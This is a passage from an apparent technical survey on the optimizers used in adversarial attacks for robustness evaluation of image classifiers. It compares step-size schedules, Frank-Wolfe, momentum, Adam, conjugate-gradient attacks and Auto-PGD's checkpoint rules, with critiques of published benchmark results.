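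The table compares these rules over 100 iterations. All rows except GAMA-PGD start from 0.25ε.

| Schedule | Reach | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25ε | 0.25ε |
| Linear | 12.6ε | 0.0025ε |
| Cosine | 12.6ε | 0.00006ε |
| Tenfold cuts at 50 and 75 | 13.2ε | 0.0025ε |
| GAMA-PGD | about 125ε | 0.02ε |

With 100 iterations, all of these schedules can cross the ball many times. With ten, linear decay from 0.25ε can move a total of only 1.4ε, less than the 2ε needed to cross from one edge to the other. Doubling the initial step from the usual 2.5ε/N to 5ε/N, where N is the number of iterations, makes the crossing possible.

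For its first 60 iterations, GAMA-PGD jumps between corners of the ball, the behaviour that Croce and Hein call an informed random search. The smaller steps then refine the result. After the second cut, a pixel can move only about 0.3ε in total, so a pixel at the wrong edge will stay near it. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues start with a similarly long step of 0.1, which is about 3.2ε when ε = 8/255.

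When the step-size schedule depends on N, extra iterations can raise the measured robust accuracy, which they cannot do with a fixed η. Under linear decay, a 100-step run and a 200-step run from the same start take different steps from the second iteration onwards, so the longer run may miss an adversarial example that the shorter one found. An evaluator who has already run the shorter attack should keep the adversarial examples it found.

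The evidence that lowering the step size by itself strengthens an attack is weak. Gowal and colleagues say that a schedule can offset some of the effects of gradient masking without many more steps, and that the right schedule depends on the optimizer, model and dataset. They also found that the common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a constant η near ε/10 was suboptimal on every model they had tested over the previous year. But the starting point they suggest changes the optimizer, loss and schedule together, so this finding doesn't show how much the schedule contributes.

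Sriramanan and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of the step schedule in their ablations, where no two rows differ only in the schedule. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, for 100 steps. Robust accuracy was 55.61% with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the margin loss and 53.29% with the full GAMA-PGD. The full attack computes the margin from probabilities and adds a term that rewards any change in the model's output and fades to zero over the first 25 iterations. To measure the schedule's effect, an evaluator would have to keep the loss, starting points, optimizer and N the same, and compare the schedule with the best of several fixed steps. Against a single fixed step, the schedule could do better just by passing through a better step size.

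Auto-PGD also lowers its step size, but decides at checkpoints whether to halve it, according to the progress of the run.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks

The Frank-Wolfe method stays inside the ball without any projection onto it. At each iteration it finds the point of the ball that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves a fraction γ of the way there. In the L-infinity ball that point is a corner, and the total change δ to the image becomes

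δ ← (1 − γ)·δ + γ·ε·sign(g)

Apart from clipping to valid pixel values, the Frank-Wolfe update is a sign step of size γε combined with a pull back towards the original image. A pixel whose value keeps moving towards the same edge takes smaller and smaller steps, because each step covers a fraction γ of the remaining distance. In the example with the peak at 1.7, Frank-Wolfe with γ = 0.25 reaches 0.68 after four iterations and 0.94 after ten, while the sign step of 0.25 reaches the edge in four.

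The shrinkage does not help when a pixel's gradient reverses, which is when it is most needed, because the target jumps to the opposite edge and the next step can be larger than the last. With the peak at 0.3 and γ = 0.25, the iterate keeps swinging within a band from −0.025 to 0.475, twice as wide as the band for a fixed sign step of 0.25. For the iterate to settle, γ itself has to fall. The standard choice is γ = 2/(k + 2) at iteration k, starting from k = 0.

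The convergence guarantees resemble those for PGD. On smooth convex problems, *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives an error bound that falls roughly as 1/N. On smooth non-convex problems, the guarantee summarized in *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) covers only the smallest gap G seen so far. Its bound falls as 1/√N, so reducing it to a quarter takes 16 times as many iterations. Chen and colleagues prove the same rate for their attack, which adds momentum.

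Chen and colleagues tuned PGD by grid search before comparing it with Frank-Wolfe on two undefended models. Each attack tried to force a chosen wrong class and succeeded on every image. PGD needed an average of 6.2 iterations on MNIST and 8.7 on ImageNet, while Frank-Wolfe needed 3.3 and 4.8. Much of Frank-Wolfe's advantage probably comes from momentum, because a sign-step attack with momentum needed 4.0 and 5.0. Since all three attacks succeeded every time, the experiment can't show which would leave the lowest robust accuracy on a defended model.

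Frank-Wolfe also produced smaller changes on ImageNet, with an average largest pixel change of 0.019 against 0.049 for PGD at ε = 0.05. Most of this difference follows from the step sizes, though Chen and colleagues credit the pull towards the original image. The tuned γ was 0.1, which limits the change after 4.8 iterations to about 0.020. PGD's tuned step was 0.03, enough to cross the radius in two iterations. Changes smaller than ε don't count in an attack's favour when it is judged by robust accuracy.

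Sriramanan and colleagues also built GAMA-FW, a Frank-Wolfe attack that starts with γ = 0.5 and cuts it fivefold at iterations 60 and 85. After 100 steps, GAMA-FW and GAMA-PGD were almost equally strong on ten defended CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracy differing by at most 0.11 points. After ten steps on the TRADES network, GAMA-FW was stronger, leaving 54.27% robust accuracy against 54.95% for GAMA-PGD. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute this to faster convergence, but their comparison does not separate the effect of the update rule from that of the step sizes.

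A December 2025 comparison favours Frank-Wolfe far more strongly, but its PGD baseline is not credible. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, report accuracies for undefended models under L1 attacks of one to ten iterations. They give no step size for PGD and describe no tuning. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy, ten iterations at the largest radius, 64/255, reduced accuracy to 94.19% with PGD and 92.08% with Frank-Wolfe. Increasing the radius eightfold lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.05 points.

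PGD seems to have gone wrong by spreading its changes over too many values. The L1 radius limits the sum of all changes, and 64/255 is enough to move one colour value by a quarter of its range. Frank-Wolfe altered fewer than three values per image on average, while PGD altered about 2,957 of the 3,072. Spread evenly over that many values, the allowed change is roughly a fiftieth of a brightness level per value. Sign steps would cause this, as would raw-gradient steps that were too short. With a long enough raw-gradient step, exact projection onto the L1 ball removes all but the largest entries, and PGD makes nearly the same sparse changes as Frank-Wolfe.

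One of the paper's results also looks like a copying error. The four accuracies and the average number of altered values for ten-step Frank-Wolfe on a vision transformer are identical to those for the CIFAR-10 network above. After five steps at the largest radius, Frank-Wolfe lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%.

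## Momentum, Nesterov acceleration, Adam and conjugate gradients

Besides scheduling the size of its steps, an attack can change their direction by reusing gradients from earlier iterations. This could help when pixels keep swinging across their best values, when some pixels move too slowly, or when the search stays in one part of the ball. The methods below all need one gradient per iteration, so runs with the same N take about the same amount of computation.

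### Momentum before and after the sign

Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous move to each step. With gₜ for the gradient at xₜ, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η·gₜ + β·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Moves in a consistent direction build up, to ten times the plain step when β = 0.9, while moves in alternating directions partly cancel.

Croce and Hein adapt this to sign steps by mixing the new step with the previous move:

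z = Π( xₜ + η·sign(gₜ) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + a·(z − xₜ) + (1 − a)·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Auto-PGD uses a momentum update with the weight a set to 0.75. The two weights, a and 1 − a, add up to 1, so a pixel never moves more than η per iteration, and momentum does not increase how far the pixel can travel. If the gradient sign flips at every iteration, the moves shrink to 0.6η.

MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead accumulates the gradients in a running total m and takes the sign afterwards:

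m ← μ·m + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η·sign(m) )

Here ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With the usual μ = 1, all past gradients count equally. A brief reversal of a pixel's gradient can then leave the direction of its step unchanged, but a lasting reversal also takes longer to change that direction. Because the update takes the sign after accumulating the gradients, each pixel still moves by the full η unless its accumulated gradient is exactly zero.

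### Nesterov's look-ahead gradient

Nesterov's method computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the iterate. A sign-step attack does this by replacing gₜ in the MI-FGSM total with the gradient at xₜ + η·μ·m.

Nesterov's method is known for its speed on smooth convex problems. Let L again be the limit on how fast the gradient changes, and R the initial distance to the optimum. With suitable step sizes, the error after N iterations is at most LR²/(2N) for the ordinary gradient method and 2LR²/(N + 1)² for Nesterov's. The second bound is about a third of the first at N = 10 and a twenty-fifth at N = 100. This result still holds with projection onto the ball.

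Nesterov's faster rate does not carry over to sign-gradient attacks, because its proof relies on steps that shrink with the gradient and on a particular sequence of momentum weights. Faster convergence also would not remove the error that a constant sign step leaves near the maximum. The proof also needs the gradient to have a finite Lipschitz constant L, which the kinks in a ReLU network rule out. On convex problems with kinks, the best worst-case rate for methods that use only gradients is 1/√N after N steps, which the plain method already achieves with a well-chosen step size. Neither rate is guaranteed for a real network, because its loss is not concave.

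A Nesterov attack runs the model at the look-ahead point, which may lie outside the ball, so checking the actual iterate takes another run. The attack can avoid this by projecting the look-ahead point onto the ball before running the model, then testing that point as a candidate adversarial example.

Croce and Hein, Sriramanan and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues did not include Nesterov steps in the optimizer comparisons discussed below, so their results don't show how look-ahead gradients affect robust accuracy on the model under attack.

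### The four updates on one pixel

The earlier one-dimensional example, maximizing −(x − 0.3)² starting from x = 0 with η = 0.25, shows how the updates differ. With plain sign steps, x alternates between 0.25 and 0.5. The table uses a = 0.75 for momentum and μ = 1 for the next two columns. The last column shows Adam, which is defined below.

| Iteration | Momentum | MI-FGSM | Nesterov look-ahead | Adam |
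|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.446 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.401 |
| 6 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.304 |
| 7 | 0.377 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.165 |

MI-FGSM makes a pixel's oscillation around the peak three times as wide as it is with plain sign steps, because the accumulated gradient keeps its sign for a while after the pixel has passed the peak. Nesterov's look-ahead reverses the sign sooner and restores the original width, so here it only undoes the harm done by accumulation.

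The result with momentum depends on the starting point. From 0, the iterate ends in a four-step cycle between about 0.16 and 0.51, a wider swing than without momentum. From 0.1, it ends up alternating between 0.23 and 0.38, a narrower swing than without momentum. Only Adam closes in on the peak. It overshoots by 0.21, then 0.14, then 0.10, because the gradients it averages shrink near the maximum.

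A real attack changes thousands of pixels, and the value of each pixel that maximizes the loss shifts as the others change. Accumulating gradients can help by keeping a pixel moving in the same direction when its gradient reverses misleadingly. This may be why the attacks by Chen and colleagues on undefended networks needed fewer iterations with momentum.

### Momentum on defended models

Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum in their comparison on 43 models. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of six of these models under cross-entropy attacks.

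| Model | ε/4, plain | ε/4, momentum | 2ε, plain | 2ε, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83 | 44.81 | 46.46 | 44.99 |
| Shafahi, CIFAR-10 | 45.60 | 44.50 | 48.83 | 47.07 |
| Pang (2019), CIFAR-10 | 5.96 | 5.44 | 17.23 | 9.52 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.42 | 71.48 | 62.52 | 68.88 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88 | 90.29 | 91.97 | 91.03 |
| Wong, MNIST | 87.40 | 86.30 | 90.19 | 87.23 |

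With a step size of ε/4, momentum hardly matters on CIFAR-10, changing the result by at most 0.15 points on 27 of the 31 models. The largest gain was on Shafahi's model, where longer steps had also done the most harm among the adversarially trained models.

At a step size of 2ε, momentum strengthened the attack on 22 of the 31 models. On Mądry's model, it recovered 1.47 of the 1.63 points lost by using 2ε instead of ε/4. Momentum may help by letting the attack try intermediate pixel values. With plain steps of 2ε, a pixel at the lower edge of the ball whose gradient turns positive jumps to the upper edge, whereas momentum moves it three quarters of that distance, to +0.5ε. Part of this benefit comes from multiplying the new step by 0.75, which shortens it. An attack that kept this factor but dropped the previous move would show how much the previous move adds, but Croce and Hein did not test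 one.

Momentum weakened the attack with step size 2ε on eight CIFAR-10 models, by between 0.6 and 6.7 points. On all eight, 2ε had been the best of the three step sizes tested without momentum. Croce and Hein suggest that the search works better on these models when it jumps between distant corners. If so, momentum should make it worse by damping the jumps. An evaluator who includes a 2ε run to detect such defences should therefore run it without momentum.

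Momentum helps more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At ε/4, it lowered robust accuracy on seven of the nine MNIST models, by 0.25 to 1.19 points. It also changed which step size was better, as ε/10 beat ε/4 on five of the nine models without momentum but on only one with it. In Croce and Hein's 1,000-iteration runs, momentum likewise reached clearly higher losses than plain PGD on MNIST but behaved much like it on CIFAR-10.

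Momentum makes almost no difference to L2 attacks. On the five CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, it never changed robust accuracy by more than 0.11 points, whichever loss and step size they used.

### Adam and the disagreement about it

Adam keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·gₜ

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η·m̂/(√v̂ + c) )

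Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t starts at 1. Dividing by these factors corrects for starting both averages at zero. The constant c, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.99 or 0.999 for β₂.

Adam divides by √v̂, which speeds up pixels with small gradients that raw-gradient ascent moves too slowly. The sign step already solves that problem. If β₁, β₂ and c are all zero, Adam's step becomes η·g/|g|, which is the sign step. Adam shortens a pixel's step when its gradient changes sign between iterations, which the sign step does not do. A gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 eventually produces moves of only about 0.05η, so an overly large η should do less damage.

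This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. They add that Uesato and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in 2018. But sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on models with sigmoid units, whose output flattens for large inputs. This may be because one large gradient early in a run keeps Adam's v̂ high for many iterations, so the small gradients that follow produce short steps, while the length of a sign step doesn't depend on gradient size.

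Two later comparisons favour sign steps. Sriramanan and colleagues replaced the sign steps in GAMA-PGD with Adam on the true gradients and searched over the initial step size, the schedule and the decay of the extra loss term. The best 100-step Adam run left 53.66% robust accuracy on the TRADES network, against 53.29% with sign steps, a difference of 37 images out of 10,000.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tried Adam in eight attacks on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, with 100 iterations each. The attacks were weaker with Adam in all 48 comparisons, by 0.64 to 6.47 points, so their conclusion that Adam does not significantly improve the attacks understates the result.

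The choice of loss does not explain the disagreement. Gowal and colleagues recommend Adam with the margin loss, but in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, Adam was 0.64 to 1.15 points weaker with that loss, and it was also weaker with cross-entropy and DLR.

The set-up probably explains much of the gap that Xie and colleagues found. Their Adam attack writes each pixel's change as ε·tanh(w), which keeps it within the radius without projection, and optimizes w with a step size of 0.05. A pixel needs w = 1.83 to reach 95% of the radius. Starting from w = 0, that takes about 37 iterations even if the pixel's gradient never changes sign, and crossing from −0.95ε to +0.95ε takes about 73 of the 100 iterations. This limits how far the attack can move a pixel, as happens in PGD when η is too small, and Xie and colleagues describe no tuning that would have revealed the problem.

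The step-size schedule may also matter. The gaps were widest, at 2.1 to 6.5 points, for two attacks whose sign-step versions start at 2ε, shrink the step along a cosine curve and return to 2ε after 25 iterations. For Adam, Xie and colleagues report only the initial step size. Sriramanan and colleagues searched over schedules, and their gap of 0.37 points is smaller than any of the 48.

Gowal and colleagues tuned their attacks by grid search but did not report a comparison of Adam and sign steps with everything else equal. Their tuned PGD left the TRADES network with 54.05% accuracy, while the network's leaderboard listed 56.53% for a 1,000-step sign attack. That gain cannot be attributed to Adam, because the tuning also covered the loss. Sriramanan and colleagues lowered accuracy on the same network by 1.42 points just by replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network,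 tuning lowered accuracy only from 45.21% to 45.18%.

The findings also concern different properties of an optimizer, which can tolerate a poor step size well and still be slightly weaker than well-tuned sign steps. For a single well-tuned attack, sign steps did slightly better in the controlled comparison by Sriramanan and colleagues, which covered one model. Adam is more attractive when the evaluator is attacking an unfamiliar model and can make only a few trial runs. Even then, its initial step size must be large enough to move the image far enough.

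### Conjugate gradients

If a loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, steepest ascent tends to zigzag across the sharp directions and progress slowly along the flat ones. The conjugate gradient method corrects for this by combining each gradient with the previous search direction. On a strictly convex quadratic function of n variables, it finds the exact optimum in at most n iterations if each step goes to the best point along its search direction.

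Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, built an attack on this idea, which they call Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). With angle brackets for the sum of products over all pixels, its direction s and update are

d = gₜ₋₁ − gₜ

β = −⟨gₜ, d⟩ / ⟨sₜ₋₁, d⟩

sₜ = gₜ + β·sₜ₋₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η·sign(sₜ) )

ACG sets β to zero if the denominator in β's formula is zero, and unlike many conjugate gradient methods, it allows negative β. It sets its step sizes with Auto-PGD's rule instead of a line search, which would require many more runs of the model.

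This choice of β makes ⟨sₜ, d⟩ zero, so the new direction is orthogonal to the latest change in the gradient. Taking the sign then undoes much of that correction. Suppose the gradient and search direction at two pixels were both (3, 1), and the gradient is now (−2, 0.9) because the first pixel has moved past the peak in the loss. Then β is about 0.66 and the new direction is about (−0.03, 1.56). An ordinary conjugate gradient step would barely move the first pixel, but the sign step moves both pixels by η, in the same directions as plain PGD. ACG differs from PGD only at pixels where adding β times the previous direction reverses the sign of the gradient.

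Yamamura and colleagues nevertheless found that ACG left lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 RobustBench models, using the margin loss, 100 iterations and five restarts for both attacks. The gain was less than 0.45 percentage points on half of the models and more than 1.2 points on only one, a network by Ding and colleagues, where robust accuracy was 50.33% under Auto-PGD and 44.23% under ACG. A single ACG run matched or beat five Auto-PGD runs on about three quarters of the models. With the same number of restarts, the two attacks' running times differed by no more than about 4%.

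The conjugate direction helps during the long early steps, when the attack is exploring the ball, and the gain does not seem to come from better local convergence. On Ding's network, Yamamura and colleagues got the full improvement by using the conjugate direction while the step size was 2ε and the gradient from then on. When they reversed the order, robust accuracy fell only to 49.15%.

The paths of the attacks support this reading. On the CIFAR-10 models, the highest-scoring wrong class, which the margin loss targets, changed at least once during the run for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under Auto-PGD. Of the images that only ACG caused to be misclassified, 96% ended with a different highest-scoring wrong class than in the Auto-PGD run. Auto-PGD alone succeeded on 0.06% of all images, so counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds gives a slightly tighter bound on robust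 accuracy than using one attack.

ACG also drops Auto-PGD's momentum term, so the comparison changes two things at once. Removing momentum is unlikely to explain the result on Ding's network, because in Croce and Hein's fixed-step runs with the margin loss, PGD on that network was slightly weaker without momentum at all three step sizes.

Later results cast some doubt on the smaller gains. Xie and colleagues ran ACG for 100 iterations on seven CIFAR-10 models. Two of their rows contain identical figures, so at least one is probably a copying error. On the six models with plausible figures, ACG left robust accuracy 0.04 to 0.11 points higher than Auto-PGD with the margin loss. One of these models, a 106-layer network by Rebuffi and colleagues, also appears in the original comparison. The two papers nearly agree on a single run of Auto-PGD, at 65.57% and 65.52%. For ACG, however, Yamamura and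 colleagues measured 65.30% and Xie and colleagues measured 65.62%. Xie and colleagues do not name the loss they used for ACG, and a different loss could explain the gap.

An evaluator can also explore more wrong classes by targeting them directly. On Ding's network, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with targeted DLR for 100 iterations on each of the nine wrong classes. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 41.74%, 2.5 points below ACG's result, but used 900 iterations per image compared with ACG's 500.

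## How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

ACG takes its step sizes from Auto-PGD, which starts with steps as wide as the whole ball. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress on the surrogate loss has been poor.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to fix three weaknesses of PGD with a fixed step size. The fixed size has to be a compromise between large and small steps, it doesn't depend on the iteration budget N, and it stays the same when the loss stops improving.

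### The algorithm

Let xₜ be the image after t steps, gₜ the gradient there and Π the projection. For the L-infinity ball, the attack runs as follows:

1. Set η = 2ε and take one plain sign step from the starting image x₀ to x₁. Record whichever of the two has the higher loss as the best point, x_max.
2. At each later iteration, compute the plain step z = Π( xₜ + η·sign(gₜ) ). Then mix it with the previous move: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75·(z − xₜ) + 0.25·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).
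3. If the loss at xₜ₊₁ is higher than the recorded best, make xₜ₊₁ the new x_max.
4. If t is a checkpoint, test two conditions. If either holds, halve η and replace xₜ₊₁ with x_max.
5. After N steps, return x_max.

An L2 attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of the gradient's sign. The checkpoints are the same for every image, but the conditions depend on each image's loss, so two images in one batch can have very different step sizes.

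Croce and Hein set the first step to 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, so that the run explores before it settles in one region. Because the early steps are so long, they also add momentum, which makes each move keep some of the direction of the previous one.

To see how the two-part update works on a single pixel, suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the pixel starts 3 levels below its original value, at −3, with a positive gradient. The first step has no momentum, so the pixel goes to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the plain step would take the pixel to −8, but the mixed step takes it only to 8 − 12 + 2.75 = −1.25. If the gradient stays negative, the next update gives −1.25 − 5.06 − 2.31, or about −8.6, which is outside the ball. The formula needs a second projection because momentum can carry the pixel outside the ball even though z is always an allowed image.

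### Where the checkpoints fall

Croce and Hein define the checkpoints as fractions pⱼ of the iteration budget. The first two values are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the last, but never shorter than 0.06, so the lengths are 0.22, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. Their running totals, pⱼ, are 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99, and another interval would go past 1. Checkpoint j falls at iteration pⱼ·N, rounded up.

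With N = 100 there are eight checkpoints, so η can be halved at most eight times, from 2ε to ε/128. The third column of the table follows from the first halving condition, explained below.

| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Increases in loss needed to keep η | η if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
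| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

Croce and Hein make the first interval the longest to give the attack time to explore. They cite the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD as evidence that searching the whole ball helps. Later checkpoints are closer together, so the attack can lower η more often while it refines the best image.

If η halves at every checkpoint, the steps after iteration 70 add up to just under 2ε, which is not quite enough to move a pixel from one edge of the ball to the other. By iteration 80, the remaining steps add up to about 0.73ε. If η stays the same at some checkpoints, pixels can still cross the ball later in the run.

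### The two halving conditions

Under Condition 1, the attack halves the step size η if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint increased the loss. The first checkpoint of a 100-step run comes after 22 updates, so 16 or fewer increases lead to a halving.

The threshold separates a steady climb, where nearly every step raises the loss, from a run that keeps jumping back and forth over a maximum, where only about half the steps do. The one-dimensional example with a fixed sign step jumped back and forth in this way, and so did its four-step cycle with momentum. In both cases, condition 1 would halve η at the next checkpoint.

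Croce and Hein describe the test as checking whether the loss grows fast enough, but it only counts increases and ignores their size. A run passes if the loss rises by a tiny amount at each step, but fails if a few large increases are mixed with many small decreases. The test also cannot help when every gradient entry rounds to zero. The image then never changes and the loss never rises, so Auto-PGD halves η at every checkpoint to no effect.

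Condition 2 holds if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the attack did not halve η at that checkpoint. Croce and Hein include it to stop the run from getting stuck in a cycle, which condition 1 can miss. For example, if the loss climbs for four steps, drops back on the fifth and repeats, it rises at 80% of the steps, so condition 1 would leave η unchanged for as long as the cycle lasted.

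The second part of condition 2 presumably gives a new step size time to work. It also limits condition 2 to triggering a halving at every other checkpoint at most. A run that halves η at all eight checkpoints must meet condition 1 at every checkpoint after the first.

### A worked run

The following losses are invented, for one image and N = 100. The starting loss is 0.35.

| Checkpoint | η before | Increases | Best loss before and after | Decision |
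|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2ε | 12 of 22 | 0.35, 1.10 | Condition 1: halve to ε |
| 41 | ε | 16 of 19 | 1.10, 1.62 | Keep ε |
| 57 | ε | 13 of 16 | 1.62, 1.62 | Condition 2: halve to ε/2 |
| 70 | ε/2 | 10 of 13 | 1.62, 1.62 | Keep ε/2 |

At iteration 22, the best loss has more than tripled, but the loss rose in only 12 of the 22 updates. Condition 1 requires at least 17 increases, so the attack halves η and returns to the image with loss 1.10.

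With the smaller step, the loss has risen in 16 of 19 updates by iteration 41, one more than necessary, and the best loss has reached 1.62. Neither condition holds, so the run continues from its current image, whose loss is 1.52, instead of returning to the best one.

The run then falls into a cycle. The losses from iteration 42 to 57 are

1.58, 1.30, 1.38, 1.45, 1.52, 1.58, 1.30, 1.38, 1.45, 1.52, 1.58, 1.30, 1.38, 1.45, 1.52, 1.58

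Only three of these 16 updates lowered the loss, so condition 1 does not hold. But condition 2 holds, because the best loss is still 1.62 and η did not change at iteration 41. The attack therefore halves η to ε/2 and returns to the image with loss 1.62.

At iteration 70 the best loss is still 1.62. Ten increases are just enough to avoid condition 1, and condition 2 cannot hold because the attack halved η at the previous checkpoint. The step size stays at ε/2 for another ten iterations. If the best loss has not changed by iteration 80, condition 2 will hold again.

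### Going back to the best point

Smaller steps make the search more local, so Croce and Hein want it to happen around the best image found so far. Returning to that image needs no extra gradient computation if the attack has stored the gradient there, as the Auto-PGD code in Torchattacks does.

Returning to the best point also affects momentum. The next update adds a quarter of the previous move, and the algorithm counts the jump back as that move. Suppose a pixel is at −8 at the checkpoint but at +8 in the best image. The jump is 16 levels, so momentum adds 4 levels upwards. If the pixel's gradient is negative and η is now ε/2, or 4 levels, the new step contributes only 3 levels downwards. The sum is +9, which the projection cuts back to +8, so the pixel does not move.

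This push is unrelated to the slope at the best point. It fades quickly because each later update keeps only a quarter of the previous move. Nobody seems to have measured whether the push affects robust accuracy. An implementation could avoid it by also restoring the image that came just before the best one. Yamamura and colleagues do this in ACG, which needs the earlier image and search direction to compute its next conjugate direction.

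The best point can also cause problems when an attack changes its loss during the run. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) computed the initial gradient from cross-entropy and used DLR from then on, leaving the rest of Auto-PGD unchanged. On all 12 networks they tested, robust accuracy was 0.18 to 1.10 points lower than with DLR throughout.

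The gain may come from a better first step, since a single gradient sends nearly every pixel to one edge or the other. It could also come from how the code tracks its best loss. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive on a correctly classified image. If the code kept the starting cross-entropy as its first best loss, no correctly classified image could exceed it under DLR. Every halving would then send the run back to its starting image until it found a misclassified image with a high enough DLR. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say whether they reset the best loss, but anyone who copies the idea should reset it.

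### Why the attack needs to know N in advance

Croce and Hein call Auto-PGD "budget-aware" because its checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, N. When N = 1,000, the checkpoints fall at iterations 220, 410, 570, 700, 800, 870, 930 and 990. Such a run has ten times as many steps for both exploration and refinement as a 100-step run.

If both runs start from the same image and attack a deterministic model, they are identical up to iteration 22. The shorter run may then halve its step size and return to its best point, which can make the two runs differ. By the time the shorter run ends at iteration 100, it may have halved its step size eight times, while the longer run is still taking steps of 2ε and has not reached its first checkpoint.

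An evaluator therefore can't stop a 1,000-step run at iteration 100 and report the result as a 100-step attack. The figure would still be a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the run would not have done any refinement yet. Continuing a finished 100-step run for another 900 steps isn't equivalent to a 1,000-step run either, because the step size may already be too small for the attack to explore.

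Auto-PGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, N, so plotting robust accuracy against N takes a separate run for each value. Croce and Hein ran it with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations, a total of 1,775 steps per image, whereas a single fixed-step run of 1,000 steps gives all six points. In their runs, the loss rose more slowly at first with a larger N but ended higher. As with other schedules that depend on N, this pattern is not guaranteed for every image.

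Auto-PGD is budget-aware in that it spreads its checkpoints over the N iterations the evaluator sets. It has no rule for deciding that N was too small.

### The constants in a "parameter-free" attack

Croce and Hein describe Auto-PGD as parameter-free, by which they mean that the evaluator has nothing to tune except N. The evaluator still chooses the loss and the number of restarts, and the norm and radius come with the question. The algorithm itself contains seven fixed numbers, which Croce and Hein kept the same for every model and dataset they tested:

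- the first step size, 2ε
- the momentum weight a, 0.75
- the share of updates that must raise the loss, 0.75
- the factor by which η shrinks, 2
- the first checkpoint, 0.22
- the amount by which each interval shortens, 0.03
- the shortest interval, 0.06

Croce and Hein explain why the schedule has this general shape, but not why they chose these values. Torchattacks lets the user change the share of steps that must increase the loss through its `rho` argument, so a published Auto-PGD result may use a different value from the standard one.

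Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, called the last three constants "magic numbers" and searched for better ones. They used ReACG, a version of ACG with a modified search direction, on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The search yielded 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. The second value lies outside the paper's stated search range, so that range is probably a misprint. With N = 100, these constants put the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. The first interval is almost twice as long as in Auto-PGD, and η can fall no lower than ε/32.

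Changing the constants had little effect when Yamamura and colleagues compared six sets, including the originals, with both the margin loss and DLR. For any one network and loss, the highest and lowest robust accuracy differed by at most 0.26 points. One set, which kept the first step size for 69% of the run, gave the lowest robust accuracy on three of the five networks with DLR, but the highest on three with the margin loss.

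They also put the new checkpoints into ordinary ACG and changed nothing else. Across nine networks with two losses each, this made the attack stronger in 14 of 18 comparisons and changed robust accuracy by between −0.22 and +0.26 points. So the exact position of the checkpoints hardly matters for these attacks on these networks, most of which are adversarially trained. The experiments don't test Auto-PGD itself, and they provide little evidence about models with gradient masking, where the choice of fixed step size mattered most.

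Longer runs may need different constants. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was stronger than ACG up to about 200 iterations but weaker from 400 onwards. The new checkpoints or the modified search direction could be responsible.

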